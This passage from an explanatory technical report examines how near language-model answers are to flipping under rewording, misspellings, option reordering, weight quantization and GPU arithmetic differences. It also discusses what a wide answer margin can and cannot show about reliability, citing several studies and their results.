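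*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* studied 72 cases in which rewriting a question changed Qwen's answer from correct to wrong. Moving the model's internal state at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases, while moving it the same distance in a random direction did so in 2.8%.

In another test, the researchers kept the displacement and gain of a failed rewrite but took part of the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question. This restored 33 of 44 correct answers (75%), compared with 39% for random changes of direction by the same angle. Giving a successful rewrite the direction of a failed one broke 34% of answers, compared with about 1% for random changes. Two rewrites with the same displacement and gain can therefore lead to different answers.

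The harmful direction also changes with the order of the options. The researchers rotated the options of a new set of ReClor questions and kept those that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders before any rewriting. Of 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 failed in at least one order: 28 in only one, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. If the failures had been spread at random, about one rewrite would have failed in more than one order, rather than four, so some rewrites seem to be riskier than others. Still, most failures came from a combination of wording and order.

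### Misspelt French

Missing accents and typing errors usually have a smaller effect. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the heavier French edits lowered the gold margin by only 0.10 to 0.22 nats on average, depending on the model. On the answers that went from correct to wrong, the average fall was 0.87 to 3.81 nats. (These margins are differences in average log-probability per token.)

Because there is so little net movement away from correct answers, a small original lead should be a good predictor of a flip. As noted earlier, most correct-to-wrong flips came from the quarter of correct answers with the smallest leads in probability. The table shows that quarter's share of the flips for each model. If flips were unrelated to the lead, each share would be about 25%.

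| Model | Lighter edits | Heavier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.0% | 86.7% |

The share fell in five of the six models when the edits became heavier, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Similarly, the margin became less informative under heavier compression.

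Across all questions in the study, deleting words reduced the gold margin more than misspelling them. But where heavier edits turned Gemma-3-4B's correct answers into wrong ones, the gold margin was 1.5 nats lower with the words misspelt than with them deleted. A misspelt word may therefore sometimes push the model towards a wrong answer rather than just give it less information. The comparison exaggerates this effect because it uses only questions where misspelling had already produced a wrong answer.

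### Option order and 4-bit weights

A margin can predict flips well for one version of a model and poorly for another. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, 1,200 multiple-choice questions in eight option orders each, at 16 bits per weight and again after rounding the weights. For every pair of orders, they checked whether the model chose the same option. The table sorts questions by the 16-bit model's margin and gives the share of pairs in which the model's choices differed.

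| Model | Smallest margins | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 70% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 59% | 17% |

On the questions with the widest margins, answers almost never depended on the order at 16 bits, but at 4 bits the smaller model gave different answers in half of all pairs.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the 16-bit result is partly true by definition, because a small margin means that a small push changes the answer. The way they calculate the margin adds to the problem. They average each option's probability over different orders, then take the difference between the top two averages. Suppose a model gives one option 99% in half of the orders and another option 99% in the rest. Each answer has a wide lead, but the averages are equal, so the margin is zero. Here the margin is small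 because the answers disagree, so it isn't independent evidence that small margins cause disagreement.

The 4-bit rows avoid this second problem because the margins come from one set of weights and the flips from another. The difference between 0% and 51% therefore reflects both the damage from rounding and the loss of the built-in relation between margins and flips. A cleaner test would compare the margin from a single order with flips in the other orders.

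A bias towards the letter A probably explains much of the damage in the smaller model. At 4 bits, it chose the option listed as A 78% of the time. Suppose rounding adds 3 nats to the logit of the letter A, and one option leads all the others by 2 nats on content. That option wins when it is listed first. In any other position it loses to the option listed as A, so rotating the options produces a different answer each time. An option that led by 4 nats on content would win in every position.

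One question in the study was what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 16-bit model chose flashlights and extra batteries in every order, while the 4-bit model chose option A in all four rotations, whatever was listed there. Averaging the 4-bit model's probabilities over the rotations gave flashlights 38% and the next most likely option 24%. Each option appeared under A once, so averaging cancelled the bias toward A and left the preference based on content. Over all questions, averaging four orders raised the 4-bit model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%.

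These results come from two very small models and the simplest rounding method, and better methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits. Random noise as large as the rounding errors also biased the smaller model toward certain positions, but the strength of the bias varied widely between two draws of the noise. The researchers therefore don't attribute the bias to rounding itself.

The set of fragile questions changes more clearly. A question's flip share is the proportion of order pairs on which the model's choices differ. The 16-bit and 8-bit flip shares had rank correlations of 0.95 in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger. Between 16 and 4 bits, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.64. A list of fragile questions made at 16 bits is therefore nearly as useful at 8 bits, but of little use at 4 bits for the smaller model.

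### Carrying a margin over to a new condition

How well a margin measured under one condition predicts the margin under another depends on the average shift between them and how much individual shifts vary around that average. We can estimate both by running a sample of questions under the old and new conditions. If increases and decreases in the margin are about equal, we can rank the remaining questions by how far their original margins are from zero. If the margins mostly shift in the same direction, we should instead measure that distance from −b/a, the original margin at which the options tie under the new condition. With more than two options, the average shift can differ for each option letter.

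The sample may not have to come from the same test. In Wang and colleagues' fits for passages without an introduction, LLaVA's tie point was between 1.9 and 2.2 nats on all four benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-2B's varied more, from 2.0 to 2.8 nats. A tie point from one model shouldn't be used for another. The tie point also changes when the same passage has a different introduction.

If the scatter is as large as the original margins, shifting the tie point will not make those margins useful, and measuring the margin again under the new condition is better.

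## Answers reached through long reasoning

Measuring a margin again is easy when the whole answer is one letter. A model that reasons in writing first may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and it computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. The margin at the final answer token then measures only how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning already written.

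*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives an example. Asked for Britain's current head of state, a model might first write "The current year is" and continue with 2021 or 2024. Suppose 2021 has a probability of 52% and 2024 has 48%, a margin of 0.08 nats. The model then names Elizabeth II after 2021 or Charles III after 2024, each with 99% probability, so the margin at the final answer is 4.6 nats either way. A disturbance that moves each logit by 0.05 can't overcome that margin, but it can change the year and therefore the answer.

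Under greedy decoding, the smallest margin in a text determines how large a disturbance the whole text is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose a disturbance moves no logit by more than ε at any position, as long as the preceding text is the same. If every token's margin is greater than 2ε, the first token stays the same. The second token then follows the same text, so it also stays the same, and so on to the end. In the example, the margin at the year limits ε to 0.04, whereas the margin at the final answer alone would allow 2.3. This limit is usually stricter than necessary, because the smallest margin in a long text is often between two harmless words.

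Even a tiny chance of a flip at each token adds up. If each of L tokens flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.05%, the chance is 9.5% for 200 tokens, 63% for 2,000 and 99.3% for 10,000.

### Token flips between graphics cards

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but its output can vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In BF16, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. If we add 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, we get 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. Graphics cards split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of card, the number of cards and the batch size (how many requests they process together).

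Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* FP32 is a 32-bit number format. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on twelve configurations, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning.

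| Measure across the twelve configurations | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| MATH500 problems with differing texts | Over 90% | 2.2% |

AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the larger MATH500, nearly every text changed but accuracy varied by only about a point.

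In one example from the study, two runs produced the same text until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a lead of 0.125 nats. In the second, "have" led by only 0.01 percentage points.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four benchmarks using three types of GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. At each token they recorded the margin and how much it differed between two GPUs, stopping at the first token where the two outputs diverged.

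Typical margins were wide, with medians of 4 to 19 nats depending on the model, but about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, a density of about 0.1 per nat. Felicio's formula for flips under compression can therefore be applied here too. The chance of a flip per token is half the density times the average shift, so an average shift of 0.01 nats gives the 0.05% in the example above. The table assumes a text of 2,000 tokens and uses the median shifts between cards because the study doesn't report averages.

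| Arithmetic | Median shift in the margin | Estimated chance of a flip per token | Estimated chance in 2,000 tokens | Problems with differing texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.063 nats | 0.3% | 99.8% | 31% to 100% |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit calculations | 0.00002 to 0.00004 nats | 0.0001% to 0.0002% | 0.2% to 0.4% | 0% to 0.5% |

Many of the actual texts were much shorter or longer than 2,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues' own predictions, which use the measured margins and text lengths, had a median of 1.5 times the observed share of differing texts. One possible reason is that near-ties cluster in certain problems, while the formula treats them as evenly spread and so predicts at least one flip in too many problems.

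The flips happened where the formula predicts, with a median margin of 0.125 nats in BF16 at the first differing token. The formula also implies that higher precision can't eliminate flips completely, because making the shift ten times smaller only makes them ten times rarer. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of additions in the model's largest calculations. Across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the texts then differed on only one problem. The cause was a single tied token, and the final answer was the same on all three cards.

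Some apparent hardware effects come from the prompt. Llama-3.2's standard template includes the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model two different prompts. The date change alone could make as many as 37.6% of problems appear to diverge between cards. Cooper and colleagues held the date constant to prevent this.

### From a changed token to a changed answer

A token flip can leave the reasoning intact, or change it without changing the answer. Verma (2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*) ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems with two programs for computing attention. The generated texts differed on 55.1% of the problems, compared with 0.86% when the same program ran twice. Accuracy was 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other.

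The two runs had error rates of 9.8% and 7.4%, so at most 17.2% of problems had a wrong answer in at least one run, and at least 82.8% had the correct answer in both. At least 37.9% of problems therefore had different texts but the same correct answer. The answer flip rate was between 2.4%, the difference in accuracy, and 17.2%.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing each word of a GSM8K problem's prompt changed the probability of Qwen-3.5-4B's original response. They then went through the words from most to least influential, asking the model whether its response depended on each one, and stopped at the first it called irrelevant. They set that word's stored attention vectors to zero, which removes its direct influence on later tokens, and had the model answer again with greedy decoding. They counted the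 different kinds of change separately.

The model called some word irrelevant on 92.1% of the problems. On those problems, the new responses differed from the originals as follows:

| Change | Share |
|---|---|
| First differing word concerned a number, logic or a named entity | 45.3% |
| Reasoning changed in substance, according to an AI judge | 29.4% |
| Final answer changed | 23.0% |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 13.5% |
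| Changed from correct to wrong | 4.6% |
| Changed from one wrong answer to another (the remainder) | 4.9% |

The way the method selects words explains why more answers improved than got worse. Suppressing a random candidate word raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.5%, while suppressing the most influential word regardless of the model's assessment lowered it to 44.2%. The suppression also lasts for the whole response, whereas a single flip caused by rounding changes one token and leaves the question intact. The 23.0% therefore does not estimate how often a token flip changes an answer.

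For a disturbance that flips tokens, we can write

chance of an answer flip = chance of any token flip × chance that the first flip leads to a different answer

Only the first flip matters here, because any later differences follow from it or occur in text that has already changed. If the first flip changes the answer one time in ten, the 63% from the earlier example becomes an answer flip rate of 6.3%. Long reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers more fragile overall. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text, reasoning step by step made gpt-4.1 steadier.

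A token flip can also change the result by making the reasoning longer. In Yuan and colleagues' AIME'24 runs, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16. If a test limits the length of responses, some runs may be cut off before they reach an answer. Verma found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 51.6% with a limit of 256, which cut off 59.2% of its solutions.

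### Finding the deciding token

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* proposes that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can greatly change the rest of a text. The paper calls such a token a forking token. The year in the head-of-state example was a forking token.

A small margin is not enough to identify a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that entropy-based methods often flag positions where the likely tokens mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Its method instead replaces tokens in a greedy response, samples several continuations at a temperature of 0.7, and measures how much the replacement affects the outcome.

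To see what this measures, let q(a | s) be the probability that a model ends with answer a after writing the text s. This is an average over the possible next tokens w:

q(a | s) = Σ p(w | s) × q(a | s + w)

Before the model writes the year, the probability of "Elizabeth II" is 0.52 × 0.99 + 0.48 × 0.01, or about 52%. It is 99% after "2021" and 1% after "2024", so the choice of year changes it by 98 percentage points. Choosing between "company" and "company's" should change it by almost nothing. We can find the deciding step by estimating q after each likely token and looking for the largest difference.

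This takes a lot of computation. Testing two tokens at each of 2,000 positions, with ten continuations per token and an average of 1,000 tokens left to write, requires generating 40 million tokens. Testing only the 1% of positions with margins below 0.1 nats reduces this to 400,000, but it misses forks that a larger disturbance could reach. Ten continuations also give only a rough estimate. If both tokens lead to the answer half the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the test detects only strong forks.

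The token where two solutions diverge can look unimportant. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakened a component of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours common tokens, then compared the model's solutions to three GSM8K problems with the originals. In one problem, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of its calculation. The altered model wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and got the right answer. In all three problems, the better token had already ranked second or third in the original model. The paper presents these cases only as illustrations, and they don't prove that a single token decided the answer, because the alteration stayed active throughout the text. Forcing that one token in the unaltered model would test this directly.

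Asking the model which words matter is unreliable. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues removed single words from a text and checked whether the most likely next word changed. In one case, removing an "and" 17 words earlier changed the next word from "complete" to "significant", but the model's answer was that removing it would make no difference. Across three benchmarks, the two Qwen models tested made this mistake for 31% to 80% of the words whose removal had changed the prediction.

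The timing of uncertainty within a response may also help predict errors. Chen and colleagues added the entropy at each token to a measure of how much the probabilities had changed since the previous token, and took the highest value in each response. On GSM8K, this peak separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Responses with an early peak often still ended in a correct answer, while those with a late peak were more often wrong, even when the peaks were equally high. The method needs only one run, but it predicts errors rather than flips, and it doesn't test whether another token at the peak would have changed the answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments limited responses to 128 tokens.

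### Estimating the lead from repeated answers

When a model's logits are hidden, we can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. If k of n independent samples give a certain answer, its estimated log-odds are

ln(k / (n − k))

If 18 out of 20 sampled responses reach the same answer, the estimated log-odds of that answer are ln 9, or 2.2 nats. This estimate reflects the different lines of reasoning the model might follow, unlike the margin at the final token. In the head-of-state example, repeated sampling would give log-odds of about 0.08 nats for "Elizabeth II", although the margin at the end of each response is 4.6 nats.

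The drawback is imprecision. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard way to find the range of true proportions compatible with a count.

| Samples with the answer | Estimated log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.4 nats | −0.5 to 1.3 |
| 18 of 20 | 2.2 nats | 0.8 to 3.6 |
| 20 of 20 | No finite estimate | 1.6 and above |
| 180 of 200 | 2.2 nats | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| 200 of 200 | No finite estimate | 4.0 and above |

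With 18 out of 20 samples, the true share could be from about 70% to 97%. With 20 out of 20, the formula divides by zero. Adding half a sample to each count gives 3.7 nats and adding a whole one gives 3.0, so the result depends mostly on the choice of correction. It is better to report the lower limit.

Estimating the log-odds of a firm answer takes far more samples than estimating those of an uncertain one, because the estimate depends on how often the rare alternatives appear. Getting within about half a nat takes around 60 samples if the answer's true share is 50%, 170 if it is 90%, and 1,550 if it is 99%. Sampling can therefore identify answers that are close to a tie, but it is a poor way to rank answers that a model almost always gives.

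The log-odds compare one answer with all the others combined, while the logit margin compares it with only the nearest rival. In the earlier example, the answer at 50% has ten rivals at 5% each, so its log-odds are zero even though its margin is 2.3 nats. To estimate the lead over the nearest rival, we can divide the answer's count by the runner-up's and take the logarithm.

Temperature affects the result too. For a single-token answer, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the lead, and multiplying that lead by 0.5 recovers the original. A reasoned answer has no such correction, because the temperature changes the probability of every reasoning step.

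The most common sampled answer may differ from the greedy one. Suppose a response can begin in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the first always leads to answer X while the other two lead to answer Y. Greedy decoding gives X, but 60% of samples give Y. Sampling therefore measures how likely the model is to reach an answer across all its possible reasoning, not how close one greedy response is to a flip.

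### A decision boundary for whole outputs

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, extend the margin to complete outputs. They treat every possible text as a separate option, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable texts for a prompt x, the decision potential is

Φ(x) = (ln P(y₁ | x) − ln P(y₂ | x))²

Φ is the square of the top text's lead over the second text, with the lead measured in nats. The decision boundary is the set of prompts for which the two texts are tied, so Φ is zero.

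No one can compute this exactly for long texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that one Qwen3 model has about 10 to the power of 170,000 possible outputs. They therefore draw K texts at random, calculate the probability of each, and use the two most probable. This requires log-probabilities, so it doesn't work for models that don't provide them.

The approximation can be very good for short answers. If the most probable text has a probability of 10% and the second has 5%, a theorem by Liang and colleagues implies that 74 samples will include both at least 95% of the time, which makes the estimate exact. But if each token in a 2,000-token text has a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability of about 2 in a billion, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. They acknowledge this difficulty for long and varied outputs and regard it as inherent in any decision boundary for whole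 texts.

Their general error bound is

|estimate − Φ| ≤ 2R² √( ln(4/δ) / (2K) )

where R is the difference in log-probability between the most and least probable texts in the sample. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, minus an allowance for missing the most probable text. With R = 20 nats, K = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the error can be as large as 11.8, so an exact tie could look like a lead of 3.4 nats.

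In the paper's experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, 10,000 samples kept the error below 64 in 90% of cases. Because Φ is squared, an error of that size could make a tie look like a lead of 8 nats. The researchers measured the error against an estimate from 20,000 samples rather than the true value, so the measured error doesn't account for any probable texts that both estimates missed.

Even an exact value of Φ could be misleading about how fragile the answer is. If the two most probable texts are "The answer is 12" and "It is 12", Φ may be close to zero even though the model almost always answers 12. Liang and colleagues discuss filtering out similar texts, but a measure of answer flips should add up the probabilities of all texts that reach the same answer. Sampled log-odds do this automatically because they are calculated from counts of final answers, whatever the wording.

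Greedy decoding may also fail to produce the most probable text. Suppose a response starts with A at 45% or B at 55%. After A the rest is certain, while after B the most likely continuation has a probability of 80%. The text starting with A has a probability of 45% and the most probable text starting with B has 44%, but greedy decoding picks B. At a temperature of 0.5, the B text becomes more probable, with 56% against 40%. Liang and colleagues state that changing the temperature preserves the ranking of texts by probability. That is true if the temperature rescales the probabilities of whole texts, but ordinary sampling applies it to each token separately.

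For long outputs, they suggest keeping the text written so far fixed and calculating Φ only for the next token. Φ is then the square of that token's logit margin, which is easy to compute. However, finding out whether the token affects the final answer still requires continuing the text from each alternative token.

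## What the distance can and cannot say about reliability

Someone who calls an answer reliable usually means that it is right and will stay right in use. A large flip distance seems to support this, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Answers far from a flip change less often than answers near one.
2. The perturbations in the test resemble those the model meets in use.
3. A change of answer is a fault.
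4. An answer that doesn't change is right.

### Do distant answers flip less?

No perturbation smaller than the flip distance can change the answer, so for small perturbations the premise that a larger distance means a less fragile answer is true by definition. For larger perturbations it is an empirical claim, and most studies so far support it, because the margin is much better than chance at ranking answers by how likely they are to flip.

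The main objection is that a disturbance may push the model towards one answer, as the irrelevant passages that favoured "no" did. We then have to find a new tie point for each kind of disturbance and measure each lead from there. Distances also don't carry over from one space to another, so an answer that survives a large change to the hidden state may still flip when a user mistypes one letter.

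### Does the test resemble ordinary use?

The same margins can produce very different flip rates, depending on what the model meets. Suppose a typo shifts margins with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and an unrelated passage shifts them with a standard deviation of 2 nats, both equally often in either direction. Model P has 10% of its answers at a margin of 0.5 nats, 30% at 2 nats and 60% at 5 nats. Model Q has all its answers at 2 nats. The normal curve that described flips under compression then gives these rates:

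| Perturbations | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Typos only | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| Passages only | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 90% typos, 10% passages | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% typos, 90% passages | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Model P flips nearly four times as often in the last mix as in the one above it, although its margins are the same. The two models also swap rank. Model P has the larger average margin, 3.65 nats against Model Q's 2, but Model Q flips less often when most disturbances are typos. Real models also changed rank between Huang and Zhang's two kinds of objection.

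A tester can deal with this by measuring a flip rate for each kind of perturbation and weighting the rates by how often each kind occurs in use. If the users change, only the weights need to change. These rates don't cover kinds of perturbation that nobody tested. A flip distance covers those too, provided they are measured in the same space and are all smaller than the distance. This is hard to show for text, where adding one unrelated passage amounts to thousands of edits.

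### Is a change of answer a fault?

Some edits change the right answer, and the model ought to flip. Suppose a question asks whether a 12-year-old may vote where the voting age is 18, and the only permitted edit is to raise the person's age. The right answer changes from "no" to "yes" after 6 years. Here are three imaginary models that all start with "no":

| Age at which the model switches to "yes" | Flip distance | Ages at which it is wrong |
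|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 years | 15 to 17 |
| 18 | 6 years | None |
| 30 | 18 years | 18 to 29 |

The model with the largest flip distance gives the wrong answer at the most ages. A distance of 18 years is a defect here because the correct answer changes after 6 years.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a general point of comparison for the flip distance, ε*, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes its correct label. If a model's flip distance is below ε*, its answer flips while the original answer is still correct. If the distance is above ε*, the model keeps its original answer after some change of size ε* has made a different one correct, a failure the paper calls excessive invariance. A distance equal to ε* is a good sign but doesn't prove that the model is correct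 on nearby inputs, because its answer may flip in one direction while the correct answer changes in another.

The researchers tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that the classifier would keep the correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. They then altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and asked people what they saw.

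The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the altered images, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. On 50 more images that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement was 12%. The proof was correct, but it covers only whether the classifier's label changes, and it was a mistake to assume that the right label wouldn't change either.

The researchers also compared classifiers on images changed enough that people read them as a different digit. With changes of up to 0.4, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, while one of the classifiers designed to resist perturbations gave it only 8% of the time.

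A better size limit can't fully solve the problem, because changes of the same size can differ in meaning, as one-letter edits to a text do. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as adding faint random noise. An ideal measure would always put inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because one could use it to label any input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

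#### Contrast sets

For text, people can sort the edits by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to items from existing tests that usually change the right answer. One item asks whether a sentence about two similar dogs is true of a pair of images. Changing "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set.

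Adversarial examples are nearly the opposite, because they are meant to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. The experts also wrote their edits without using a model, so that the sets would not target one model's weaknesses.

The main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. A model that never flips scores zero on any set whose edits change the right answer. These are four of the ten tests:

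| Test | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (tone of film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES (order of events in a text) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2 (statements about two images) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The consistency figures aren't comparable between tests, because BoolQ has almost five edited items per set and IMDb has one. The edited items were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, although their score on Quoref, a reading test, fell from 95.2 to 88.4.

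The clearest case of excessive stability came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. The final phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of sets. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly favoured one of the two words and hardly used the rest of the phrase.

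All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a contrast set can show that a model gives wrong answers to slightly edited versions of an item, but passing doesn't prove that the model would answer every such version correctly, because nobody can write them all.

#### Familiar answers to altered problems

Language models may also keep an answer when it should change because they may have seen a well-known problem and its solution many times in training. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how two kinds of edit can distinguish memory from reasoning. A model that recalls a solution tends to repeat it after a small edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail to produce it after a paraphrase changes only the wording. A model that works out the solution should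 change its answer after the first kind of edit and keep it after the second.

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to the conditions of school-level problems often lowered scores by more than 50%, and by more than 60% for strong models of the time such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high. The models may have taken some of the changes for misprints, because scores on the altered problems recovered somewhat when the prompt stated that the problems were correct and should be read literally. Even then, those scores stayed well below the scores on the original problems, and the added statement generally lowered scores on the originals.

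A lower score could also come from new mistakes rather than from the model repeating old answers. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests for old answers more directly. It changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts answers that would be right under the ordinary rules. Even larger models such as Qwen 32B gave these answers more often than chance would explain.

Newer models still sometimes do this. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version it is better not to switch, but several models still recommended switching. This is a single puzzle, and the study left it out of its overall comparison. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026)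 tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires.

None of those nine models used extended reasoning, and in the dice study the models without step-by-step reasoning did worst on reworded puzzles, so reasoning may remove part of the problem. Counting flips alone would not detect the problem, because a model that keeps giving the familiar answer has a flip rate of zero.

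#### Two rates instead of one

If a question has exactly one right answer, a flip is evidence of a fault as long as the edit preserves that answer, because the model must be wrong either before or after the flip. This is true even when the flip corrects an error, since the original answer was wrong. For questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request to pick a number, a flip may not indicate any fault.

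A test of reliability therefore needs to measure both how often the answer changes when it should stay the same and how often it stays the same when it should change. A model can always lower one of these rates by raising the other. When edits have a natural size, as in the voting example, we can compare the flip distance directly with the edit size at which the right answer changes.

### Is an answer that stays put right?

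A model that answers A to every question has an infinite flip distance under rewording, typing errors or rounding, but it scores only 25% on a four-option test with evenly distributed answers. Reordering the options would reveal this flaw, but it would not catch a model that always picks the longest option, which may also score no better than chance.

Real models also make stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. A method that looks for disagreement between samples can't detect such an error, because the samples all agree.

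However, fifteen samples can match even when the lead is narrow. By Wilson's method, they are compatible with a true share as low as 80%. For a single-token answer with one rival, that share means a lead of 1.4 nats at a temperature of 0.5, which corresponds to only 0.7 nats at a temperature of 1. Some self-consistent errors could therefore flip under a modest perturbation.

Data from option reordering give an idea of how common stable errors are. On the computer-security questions in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, answers that changed under rotation were wrong about three times as often as those that didn't. From the study's figures we can work out two things:

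- About 63% of all its original answers were right, but 79% of the stable ones were.
- About 36% of its errors were among the stable answers.

Stable answers were more likely to be correct here, but rechecking only the unstable ones would have missed more than a third of the errors. Stability under a weaker disturbance is weaker evidence of correctness. If the answers of a model with 60% accuracy flipped at the rates that Dutta and colleagues found for 4-bit Llama-2-70B, the answers that did not change under compression would be right 62% of the time.

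The best defence of the premise is that calibration can turn a margain into a probability of being right. That probability can be accurate across a group of answers but may be a poor guide to any particular one. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show why with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with ten answers. Each question has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the probability that any of its answers is right is 1 minus that difficulty.

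They then consider a confidence score that depends only on the question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. Its calibration error is still 0.01, and it separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83. It does well because it assigns high confidence to easy questions, where most answers are right.

Xia and colleagues also tested ten methods of estimating confidence, including several based on token probabilities, on eleven language models. Most gave steady scores when the prompt changed or the same answer was worded differently, but they were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. A confidence score, like an answer, may stay steady because it is insensitive to differences that matter.

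### Does training for wider margins help?

If small margins are associated with flips, a developer might try to widen them in training. FragileFlow, the method of Li and colleagues, does this for answers that are wrong or only narrowly right under perturbation. The main experiments set its threshold for fragile answers at the 25th percentile. For each altered question in training, FragileFlow multiplies the probability that the model gives to the wrong options by a weight that is close to 1 if the gold margin is well below the threshold and close to 0 if it is well above.

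The method averages the results in a grid, with one column for each correct option and one row for each wrong option that receives probability. Training adds a penalty on the grid's spectral norm, which measures its strongest pattern. This penalty is especially large if several correct options lose probability to the same wrong option. A second penalty discourages slight changes to the question and the trained weights from changing the model's probabilities.

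Li and colleagues added FragileFlow to three existing training methods and tested it on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, with two multiple-choice tests. This gives 18 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. The altered questions had typing errors, distracting text or a new format.

| Measure on altered questions | Comparisons that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the grid | 18 of 18 | Not comparable across models |
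| Accuracy for the worst-answered option | 16 of 18 | +2.7 points |
| Accuracy over all questions | 12 of 18 | +0.3 points |

The second row shows the lowest accuracy among groups of questions that share the same correct option. This figure varied by several points between training runs, so some individual gains are uncertain. Since overall accuracy barely rose, much of the gain may come from the model treating the options more evenly, with small losses in the other groups.

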